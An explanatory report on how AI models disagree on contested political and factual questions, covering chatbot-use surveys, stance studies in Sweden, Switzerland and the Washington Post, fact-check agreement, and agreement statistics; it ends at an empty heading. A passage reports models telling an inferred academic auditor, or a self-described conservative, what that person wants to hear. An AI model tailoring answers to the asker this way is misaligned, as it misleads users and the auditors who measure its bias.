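# Disagreement among AI models on contested questions and its effect on shared public understanding

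## What counts as disagreement between AI models?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to look up facts, check political claims and make sense of medical symptoms. Assistants from different companies can answer the same question differently. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether China is committing human rights violations in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. Eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5, answered that it is. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side. The question was worded three ways, and GPT-5 and the DeepSeek model each gave the same answer every time.

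Few cases are this clean. The same nine models split five to four on whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010. The split ran through OpenAI's own range: GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered yes, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini answered no. On the Kashmir dispute between India and Pakistan, eight of the nine came out for India when the researchers took the majority of three wordings, but seven of those eight had come out the other way at least once. It is not obvious whether to call that agreement. (All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so they serve better to illustrate disagreement than to describe what people use now.)

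A *model* is the trained language model itself. An *assistant* is the product a person uses, which combines a model with the company's standing instructions, search tools and often a memory of past conversations. Alali and colleagues ran two models on their own computers and accessed the rest through the interfaces companies offer programmers, so their results describe models. Researchers at Princeton University argue in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that the commercial products differ substantially from the models available through these interfaces. Findings about a model therefore apply only partly to the assistant built on it.

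### Three kinds of contested question

A *contested question* is one on which informed people or official bodies publicly disagree, or one with a settled answer that many people dispute. A difference between two models' answers means different things for these two kinds of question.

Some facts are settled even though many people dispute them. For example, the measles vaccine does not cause autism, and human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. If two models differ on either point, at least one of them is wrong. Counting differences on such questions gives a minimum number of errors, since two models can also give the same wrong answer.

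Other questions are empirical but open. Economists differ over how many jobs a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates, and historians differ over what set off the Arab Spring. A flat yes or no to such a question leaves out the dispute. It would arguably be worse if all nine models gave a flat yes than if they split five to four, because a person who checked several models would then find no sign that experts disagree. Ideally, models would agree in how they describe the evidence and the division among experts, but a study that records only which side each answer took will miss this kind of agreement.

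No measurement could settle a question of value. Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about themselves. Seven opposed the right and two supported it, and neither position is a factual error. Such differences are evidence about how companies built their models. Unanimity is harder to judge. All nine models favoured equal rights for women, and few people would want a dissenting model for the sake of variety. The same unanimity on abortion would leave a large part of the public with assistants that all argue against its views.

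Many questions mix these kinds. Whether the Chinese state has detained Uyghurs on a large scale is a matter of evidence, while calling the detentions a human rights violation also applies a legal and moral standard to that evidence. Two models can also classify the same question differently, so that one presents a settled fact and the other a live debate. This may be the most confusing difference for someone trying to find out what is known.

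### Telling two models apart from one unsteady model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer yes to a question and then no when asked again. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Answers also vary with the wording and language of the question and, in assistants that personalise, with the user. *Within-model variation* is the difference among one model's answers that results from any of these causes. *Between-model difference* is the difference between two models' answers to the same question. Researchers who ask each model only once cannot separate the two.

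Random variation in one model's answers can look like disagreement between models. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time, two of its answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If that model were sold under two brand names, an observer who asked each brand once would therefore record a disagreement nearly half the time. Taking the majority of three answers from each brand hardly helps with a model this inconsistent, because the majority is yes only about 65% of the time and the brands still get opposite labels in 46% of comparisons. Recording the share of yes answers over many repeats does help, because both brands then settle near 60%.

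For the Kashmir result, Alali and colleagues put each of their three wordings to each model only once, at a fairly high temperature of 0.9, so when a model reversed itself, either the new wording or chance may have been the cause. Over the whole study, which also tried opposing arguments and other languages, stances held steady in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In the other 98, the model gave conflicting answers.

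The sounder procedure is to measure how much each model disagrees with itself and count only disagreement beyond that level as disagreement between models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *When Models Disagree*, using a labelling task rather than question answering. They gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in a food-assistance programme, and had each model name every comment's main argument in a word or two. They repeated this with five wordings of the instruction. Then they compared the label sets from every pair of runs by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity was 0.13 between runs of the same model with different wordings and 0.03 between runs of different models.

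Changing the model mattered more than changing the instruction, although even a single model reused few of its own labels. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, since the calculation treats "cost" and "expense" as unrelated labels. With one wording, GPT-5.4 produced 288 distinct labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 237. With another, GPT-5.4 produced 196 and Gemini produced 274, so testing only one of those wordings would not reliably show which model makes finer distinctions. Chance could also account for some of these differences, because each wording ran only once per model. For a second task, sorting the comments into 17 fixed categories, the researchers ran the same prompt ten times per model, so that any variation between a model's runs was due to chance.

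The Princeton group used the same logic in its audit of ChatGPT. It asked each question four times through the accounts of 160 users, twice with the assistant's memory on and twice with it off. The difference between two answers in the same setting was the baseline, and the group counted only differences larger than that as an effect of memory.

### Refusals, balanced answers and emphasis

Two models can differ without taking opposite sides, as when one answers and the other declines or only sets out the case for each side. How often models take a side depends heavily on the question. Alali and colleagues found that their models took a side in almost all cases, but some of their prompts ended with the names of the two countries in brackets, which invites a choice. The Algorithms+Elections Project had users ask whom to vote for in Senate races, and its two AI judges found only two outright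 recommendations in 576 answers.

Refusals also create a scoring problem. Suppose one model answers ten questions, and a second answers five of them and declines the rest. They agree on four of the five that both answered. Agreement is 80% if the researcher drops the refusals, but 40% if refusals count as different answers. Placing refusals at the midpoint of a scale from opposed to supportive makes a model that declines to answer look like one with moderate views.

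Differences in emphasis are the hardest to detect. Najera and colleagues compared four models that averaged 93% to 96% accuracy in identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but produced very different lists of what the comments were about. Two assistants could likewise reach the same verdict on a tax proposal after one wrote three paragraphs on growth and the other wrote three on inequality, and a study that scored only the verdict would record perfect agreement.

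### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It is easy to inflate. If nearly every claim in a test is true, two models that label almost everything "true" will agree almost all the time, whether or not they can tell true claims from false ones. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic from the study of how consistently people code texts, corrects for this:

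alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For two models, observed disagreement is the share of claims on which they differ. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. Alpha is 1 when the models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

If two models each label ten claims as true or false and agree on eight, alpha depends on how many of the 20 labels are "true" and how many are "false".

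| | 10 "true", 10 "false" | 18 "true", 2 "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims both models call true | 4 | 8 |
| Claims both models call false | 4 | 0 |
| Claims on which they differ | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

When the 20 labels are evenly split, 10 of the 19 left after the first draw differ from the one drawn, so expected disagreement is 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.53, about 0.62. With 18 "true" labels and 2 "false" ones, the chance of drawing two different labels falls to 2 × (18 × 2)/(20 × 19), or 0.19. The models differ slightly more often than that, so alpha drops just below zero. This happens because the two "false" labels in the table fell on different claims, so the models never agreed that a claim was false.

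A low alpha does not mean the models are bad. If all ten claims were true and each model got one wrong, each would be 90% accurate, but alpha would still be −0.06. Alpha does not measure accuracy, and it changes with the mix of claims in the test. Two studies with different mixes can report very different alphas for equally capable models, so studies should also report raw agreement and the split of labels. Agreement above chance is also a weak standard for models trained on much the same text.

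On political issues, researchers often score a model's *stance*, the side its answer takes, on a scale from opposed to supportive. The *correlation* between two models' stances shows whether they tend to be more supportive on the same issues, and the *mean distance* shows how far apart their scores are on average. A strong correlation does not show whether two models would give a voter the same advice. If one model scores 1, 2 and 3 on three issues and another scores 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the models are two points apart on every issue. Models that score 3, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 3 have a correlation of −0.5 even though they are never more than a point apart.

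### Shared public understanding and polarization

*Shared public understanding* is the overlap in what members of a public believe about facts and about which questions are open. Two neighbours who vote for opposing parties can still share much of this understanding if both accept the same unemployment figure and know that economists dispute its causes. Overlap does not guarantee accuracy, since a whole public can share a false belief.

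*Polarization* is a widening gap between groups, which can be in their opinions, factual beliefs or feelings. Supporters of two parties polarize in their opinions when they move further apart on gun control, for example, and in their factual beliefs when they move further apart on whether crime has risen. They polarize in their feelings when they come to dislike each other more. Political scientists call this affective polarization and usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). One gap can widen without the others. For example, people may grow more hostile to the other party without changing their minds on any policy.

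Shared understanding can also shrink without polarization. If assistants gave widely scattered answers on a factual matter, and people chose their assistant without regard to politics, beliefs would become more scattered within each party, but the average gap between the parties would not change. Differences between models would polarize the public only if people on different political sides used different assistants or received different answers from the same one.

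### How many people ask

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, including 42% who used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. ChatGPT was the most widely used, with 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%). Those shares add up to more than 100%, so many people must use more than one chatbot.

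Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend on what pollsters ask. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported for Pew that 8% of adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for this purpose. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares this with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how the question is asked. In Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. The newsletter caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

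These polls measure different things. Fewer people use a chatbot for one particular election than have ever asked one about politics, and those who planned in May to use one may not have done so. The low figure better indicates how many people were consulting chatbots about the midterms as the vote approached, and the high ones how many might consult them on some political question. Of Pew's 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. Two in five, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

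Health figures also vary with the wording, though less. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 20% of Americans used AI for medical advice, the same as Pew's February result. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey that listed eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor, and 34% of respondents said yes to at least one. Some of that rise may be real growth over four months, but some may come from the wording, since a person who pastes in a blood test may well not think of it as getting medical advice.

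News is a smaller use of AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents across its international survey used them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Use was higher among people who placed themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%), which the institute links to their greater interest in news.

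These surveys all count people who knowingly use AI, but many others see its answers without seeking them out. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

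## How far apart are AI models on political questions?

Findings from 2026 conflict on how far apart AI models are politically. In Swedish writing tasks, four of six models produced nearly the same political profile. On a Swiss questionnaire, models from different companies resembled one another more than politicians of a single party do. Yet on real Swiss referenda, two leading models gave opposite answers more than half the time. In an American newspaper's test, one model argued a single side in most of its answers, while another gave both sides almost every time. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions, the answers models are allowed to give, and how researchers score those answers.

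### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

Many people ask chatbots for help with writing, but most don't ask them to fill in political questionnaires. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) therefore had six models write about politics in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 proposals, such as adopting the euro, from three popular online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks adapted from real chatbot requests, including essays, speeches, tweets and press releases. They wrote each combination as a neutral request, a request for the case in favour and a request for the case against. This gave 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in all, and nearly 99% of them produced usable text.

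Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, balanced, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The researchers scored the five stances from +2 to −2, then averaged each model's scores over the neutral prompts to get its position on each proposal.

| Model | Proposals on which at least half the texts were balanced | Proposals on which at least half the texts were only in favour | Average correlation with the other five models | Average distance from the other five models |
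|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 22 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

These averages understate how close Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral are to one another, because each average includes the distances to GPT and Grok. The four are about 0.18 points apart on a scale four points wide.

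GPT and Grok stand out for different reasons. GPT ranked the proposals much as the other models did, but it usually wrote balanced text where they argued for one side. Grok ranked the proposals differently. It averaged +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, compared with −0.03 for the other five models. It was also 0.7 to 0.9 points more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison.

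Some of that gap may reflect a habit of agreeing with proposals rather than a political leaning. Grok wrote one-sided support more often than any other model, and a model that argues for whatever proposal it receives will look tough on crime if the proposals are for tougher sentences. Two proposals on gender help separate these explanations because they point in opposite political directions. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the other models +0.83. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok averaged +1.92 and the others +0.79. A habit of agreeing would have raised Grok's average on both. Grok was not uniform, though. Of its 77 texts on a third legal gender, 37 argued against, 12 argued in favour, 25 were balanced and three were refusals.

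On average, the other five models supported both of those proposals, which is also odd because one would extend legal recognition and the other would repeal an existing reform. The wording of the prompts is a likely cause. The researchers' example of a supposedly neutral task is an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 neutral proposals.

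To measure how much this kind of prompt matters, Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini neutral prompts on six contested topics. Some were made by inserting a topic into a template, as in Sweden, and others were written by a model to resemble real requests. On a scale that also ran from −2 to +2, answers to the templated prompts were 0.48 from neutral on average, and answers to the more natural ones were 0.07. The Swedish results therefore probably overstate how far the models are from neutral. Comparisons between the six models tested there are more reliable because all received the same prompts, though some models may follow a leading prompt more readily than others.

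The voter guides also record where Sweden's eight parliamentary parties stand, so Bruinsma and colleagues could measure each model's distance from each party. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at a distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. But after a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

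Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 but never 0, so on the distance measure a model that wrote balanced text on every question would come out closest to the party with the mildest answers. Comparing the models' distances from the same party is more informative, and it shows Grok visibly but modestly to the right of the others. Grok was 1.92 points from the socialist Left Party, compared with 1.71 to 1.78 for the other models, and 1.57 points from the nationalist Sweden Democrats, compared with 1.68 to 1.75 for the others.

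Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as reassuring. The averages fit that headline, but an average near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. The AI judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for human coders to check, but published before the coding was finished. A different judge might have given different scores. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, for example, Claude and GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs of answers differently for even-handedness.

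The differences between the six models nearly disappeared once the prompt named a side. When asked for the case in favour, they supplied it 83% to 93% of the time, and when asked for the case against, they did so 97% to 99% of the time.

### A questionnaire and 48 real votes in Switzerland

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models with two instruments from Swiss politics. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire that voters use to find candidates who share their views. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage. Each model received the arguments for and against and had to answer yes, rather yes, rather no or no. Barmettler compared 66 models from 27 families with 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, who had answered the same questions.

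All 66 models fell within a small region to the left of the parliament's average, with no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models. Barmettler then compared the flagship models of 19 families in pairs. Their average agreement was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party.

Those percentages are not shares of identical answers. With yes counted as 100, rather yes as 75, rather no as 25 and no as 0, the formula is:

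agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

A "yes" and a "rather yes" to the same question count as 93.75% agreement, while a "yes" and a "no" count as 0%. The models' 92.3% agreement corresponds to a typical difference (root mean square) of about 28 points per question, and the party colleagues' 88.6% to about 34, so the models were only somewhat closer together. They were also a selected group. Barmettler left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, which refused 84% of the questions.

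For the second instrument, he gave nine flagship models the official booklets for 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. His main results come from the short German summaries. Gemini refused to vote on 98% of those, which left eight models.

The models that had seemed alike differed a great deal on these referenda. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48 proposals, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 31. Even if Llama supported all three that Grok supported, the two would still have voted differently on 28 proposals, or 58% of them.

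Grok's votes look more like a general tendency to vote no than a political leaning. It voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive position and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Mistral Large 2512 showed the same tendency, with 78% and 88%. The tendency depends partly on how much information the model receives. Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full booklet, including the arguments on both sides.

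Agreement with the Swiss public also varied widely. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referenda (97.9%) and Grok in 29 (60.4%). These figures are not a reliable measure of how well each model represents Swiss voters, because the training data probably included news reports of most of the results. GPT-5.4 even matched the result in 12 of the 13 close referenda, in which the winning side took 55% of the vote or less, and those results seem hard to predict from a short summary of the proposal.

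Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for this part of his analysis. He checked whether models did worse on referenda held after their release and found no significant drop. But the two models for which he gives figures, Llama and Cohere's Command A, had only eight later referenda each. Llama's rate fell from 75% to 62.5% and Command A's from 80% to 75%, but these samples are too small to show whether memorisation occurred. Results for these two models also provide little evidence about GPT-5.4.

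The parties closest to the models also differed between the questionnaire and the referenda. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referenda, most models were closest to The Centre or to the Liberals, a centre-right party. The models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to The Centre on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda, although eight models are too few to establish whether the two are related.

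Barmettler prefers to explain the shift by the difference between questionnaire items, which state principles, and referendums, which propose specific laws with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals when given the details will move from the left towards the centre even if its values stay the same. This is plausible, but his claim that memorised results could not have caused the shift seems too strong. A model that reproduced past results would agree most with the parties that had backed the winning side most often, and in Switzerland those are often centre parties.

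Changing the language of the questions changed some models' votes far more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referenda, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral's yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the 82% to about 48%. The shifts did not follow the real differences between French-speaking and German-speaking voters, so the models were not imitating the local politics of each language.

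### The Washington Post's short answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these shares of left-only answers:

- GPT-5.5: 80%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70%
- Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab: 50%
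- Claude Opus 4.8: 43%
- Grok 4.3: 40%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7%

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-only answers. These figures are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so they are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differ by only one question, while GPT and Gemini differ by 22, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

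The main objection is that the Post told the models to use no more than 30 words. That is hardly enough to state one argument properly, let alone two, and few people ask for political information in that form. The Post also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title, which may have led a model to think it should argue a case.

Gemini had the same 30-word limit and nearly always included both sides, so the limit alone cannot explain why the models differed. The limit may still have exaggerated the differences by forcing each model to choose what to drop.

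Rerunning the questions without the word limit supports that reading. GPT-5.5's left-only share falls from 80% to 62%, and to 34% when the remaining style instructions are also removed. For Claude Opus 4.8, a rerun with the Post's instructions gives 38%, close to the published figure, and the share falls to 17% without the word limit and 9% with no instructions. AI models scored these reruns, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drops are large. More than half of GPT's 80% seems to come from the format, though GPT is still the more one-sided of the two models without the instructions.

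The choice of questions raised the left-only shares further. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying conquest could strengthen the economy. A model that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning, even though many conservatives would say the same. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a "balanced" answer would misstate the facts.

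Counting the sides an answer presents also misses bias in which side it favours. A model could give an argument from each side every time and always conclude for the left. Longer answers from GPT-5.5 usually include both sides, but many still favour the left-leaning one, so the Post's test may have been too lenient on this point.

OpenAI's own figure is very different. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The estimate is for earlier models and is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. Even if it is correct, a voter who asks about taxes can learn little from it about how likely the answer is to be biased.

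### Why the instrument changes the gap

Companies' models trade places from one test to the next.

| Company | Sweden: proposals with mostly balanced texts | Switzerland: yes votes on referenda (short German summary) | Washington Post: left-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77 of 107 | 48% | 80% |
| Google | 43 of 107 | refused 98% | 7% |
| Anthropic | 31 of 107 | 50% | 43% |
| Mistral | 22 of 107 | 17% | not in the test |
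| DeepSeek | 11 of 107 | 54% | 70% |
| xAI (Grok) | 9 of 107 | 6% | 40% |

OpenAI had the most balanced model in the Swedish study and the most one-sided one in the Post's test. The versions were different, so part of the reversal may be a real change between models. A version change can't explain the results for Mistral Large 2512, which was in both the Swedish and Swiss studies. It wrote mostly one-sided support for 31 Swedish proposals and mostly opposition to none, but voted no on 40 of 48 Swiss ones. The topics differed, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large reversal. The tasks may also have contributed, because being asked to write about a proposal invites arguments for it, while voting no is an easy way to keep things as they are.

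A cleaner test keeps the topic fixed and changes only the format. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) did this with politicians' posts on X. For each post, a model chose its stance from a list of options, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment for a repost. For Google's small Gemma-3-12B model, the researchers kept 1,460 cases in which at least four of five multiple-choice wordings gave the same stance. All three formats agreed in only 714 of those cases (48.9%). Annotators examined 30 of the mismatches and often found that the model had hedged in one format rather than reversed its stance. Larger models may well be more consistent, so the figure shows only that format alone can matter this much.

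Forced choices can make the gap between models look larger or smaller than it is. If one model rates the case for a law slightly stronger than the case against and another rates it slightly weaker, their essays might be almost indistinguishable, but a yes-or-no vote would put them on opposite sides. If twenty models all sit slightly closer to the Greens than to any other party, a measure of distance would place them near several parties, but asking them to pick one would produce a unanimous Green vote.

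*Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, describes how nearly twenty AI models "voted" in the German state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The Greens came first with 39.5%, and neither the centre-right CDU nor the far-right AfD, which won the real election, took a seat. Grok preferred the pro-business FDP. This exercise is not enough to conclude that the models are that far from German voters.

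Models can also infer from the format who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models to describe the likely author of a standard multiple-choice political question. In 94% of the 353 answers, the models described a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and they often cited the format as the clue. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Questionnaire results may therefore partly reflect how models answer academics. This concern applies to Smartvote as much as to American surveys, although models' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what drives their answers.

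### Findings that hold across instruments

Most models fall in the same part of the political spectrum. Törnberg and Schimmel found that all six models they tested were left of centre on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and on two sets of questions from Pew Research Center. On 1,540 survey questions, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans ranged only from 57% to 63% across the models. However, all six moved to the right of centre on the most partisan questions when the prompt came from a self-described conservative Republican.

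Role-play tests give similar results. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) led eight models through 20 unfolding situations, such as a workplace union dispute, and had three AI judges score the values in their responses from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8. The judges' scores skewed somewhat toward the liberal end, since they gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5. Relative to that score, the seven models are about 9 to 23 points to the left, which is not very far on a 200-point scale.

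How "left" this region looks depends on the country. Support for public health insurance, for example, can be a partisan position in Texas without being one in Stockholm. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, whereas in Sweden the models ended up near the middle. They suggest this is because Swedish politics is further left, for example on taxes and welfare.

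Within the common region, models differ on particular issues, and Grok is the clearest case. In the Post's test, it gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with its owner Elon Musk's public position, but it leaned left more often than right overall. In the Swedish results, it also differed from the other models on gender, migration and crime. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, Grok's scores varied from one situation to the next almost four times as much as GPT's, so its near-central average combines strong positions on both sides.

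This variation may explain why Grok gets contradictory labels. According to NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a study by the company Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right and those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the left. A month later the Post found Grok leaning left. These findings could both be right if one set of questions covered more of the topics on which Grok differs from the other models. A model's average lean across many issues is a poor guide to its lean on any one issue.

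Models also differ in their willingness to take a side, though which models are most willing is less consistent. Before Spain's general election, chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, and Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to state a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). ChatGPT's result contrasts with the balanced texts that OpenAI's model wrote in Sweden.

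Gemini 3.1 Pro has abstained more consistently. It refused to answer most of the Swiss questionnaire and almost every short German ballot, and it gave both sides in nearly all of its answers to the Post. Yet it refused only 13% of the Swiss referenda when it received the full booklet. Whether Gemini takes a side can therefore depend on how much text a voter includes with the question.

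## How often do AI models disagree about whether a claim is true?

How often AI models disagree about factual claims depends heavily on what counts as disagreement. In a July 2026 comparison, five models disagreed on 63% of claims by the loosest definition and 3% by the strictest.

### Five models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by researchers from the fact-checking company Lenz and two academic institutions, tested five AI models on 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz's website. Lenz rewrote each claim to remove emotional or ambiguous wording, and all five models received the same text. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, and all of them could search the web. Each model explained its reasoning in a few sentences, chose one of five verdicts from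 "true" to "false", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The study excluded three claims that lacked a usable verdict, leaving 997.

| Gap between the two furthest verdicts | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all five say "true" | 365 | 37% |
| One step | "true" and "mostly true" | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | "true" and "mixed" | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | "true" and "mostly false" | 75 | 8% |
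| Four steps | "true" and "false" | 34 | 3% |

The five models did not all give the same verdict on 63% of claims. However, their verdicts lay within one step of each other on 77% of claims, and one model answered "true" while another answered "false" on only 3%. It is equally accurate to say that AI models disagree on most claims and that they rarely contradict each other outright.

The 63% also depends on the number of models, since any one of the five can break unanimity. Adding a sixth could raise the figure but not lower it. A person who consults only two assistants will see less disagreement. Averaged over the ten possible pairs, two models gave different verdicts on about 37% of claims. A random pair contradicted each other outright, with one answering "true" and the other "false", on at most about 2% of claims, because even when a claim received both answers, no more than six of the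 ten pairs could be split that way.

Disagreement matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a claim when one model leans towards true and another towards false. This was so in all 109 cases (11%) with a gap of three or four steps. It was also so in some of the two-step gaps ("mostly true" against "mostly false"), so the full share is between 11% and 23%.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, using a version for ordered scales that counts large differences between ratings as worse than small ones. By convention, researchers rely on coded data when alpha is at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. People do not necessarily agree more than models do. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites a score of 0.619 for human annotators on AVeriTeC, another collection of real-world claims, though on a different measure of agreement.

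### Habits with the scale

Gemini and Sonar agreed least often, on 49% of claims, and Gemini and Grok agreed most often, on 76%. Much of that range comes from how often each model used the middle of the scale. Gemini rated 83% of claims simply true or false, while Sonar did so for 43%. Those two models differed on 51% of claims. Given how often each used each verdict, they would have differed on at least 40% even if they had assessed the evidence in the same way.

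The five models rarely agreed unanimously on middle verdicts such as "mostly true". When at least three models called a claim true, all five did so 54% of the time. The figure was 51% for "false" and 5% for "mostly true". Nuanced claims may be harder to judge, or the models may draw the line between "true" and "mostly true" in different places. Both probably contribute, but the verdicts alone are not enough to separate their effects.

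Disagreement varied less by subject than one might expect.

| Subject | Claims | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 181 | 75% | 30% |
| Politics | 173 | 66% | 25% |
| Technology | 58 | 66% | 19% |
| Law | 62 | 65% | 29% |
| Finance | 53 | 62% | 26% |
| Science | 156 | 61% | 22% |
| General | 150 | 59% | 24% |
| History | 164 | 54% | 13% |

Disagreement is clearly most common on health claims and least common on history claims. The other topics can't be ranked with confidence because their rates are too close together and some of the groups are too small. The disagreement rate for politics is only slightly above the overall average.

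The models often disagreed most about obscure claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists twenty claims that some models rated "true" and others "false", and only two of them come under politics. Others concern whether a lossless copy of a particular album exists, or why a Turkish YouTuber delayed a video. A few are about more familiar subjects. On the claim that slavery is illegal in every country, Gemini answered "true", Claude and Grok "mostly true", and GPT and Sonar "false". Another claim, which a voter might well ask an assistant about, was that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran. Claude and Gemini answered "true", Grok "false", and GPT and Sonar "mostly false".

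### Confidence as a warning sign

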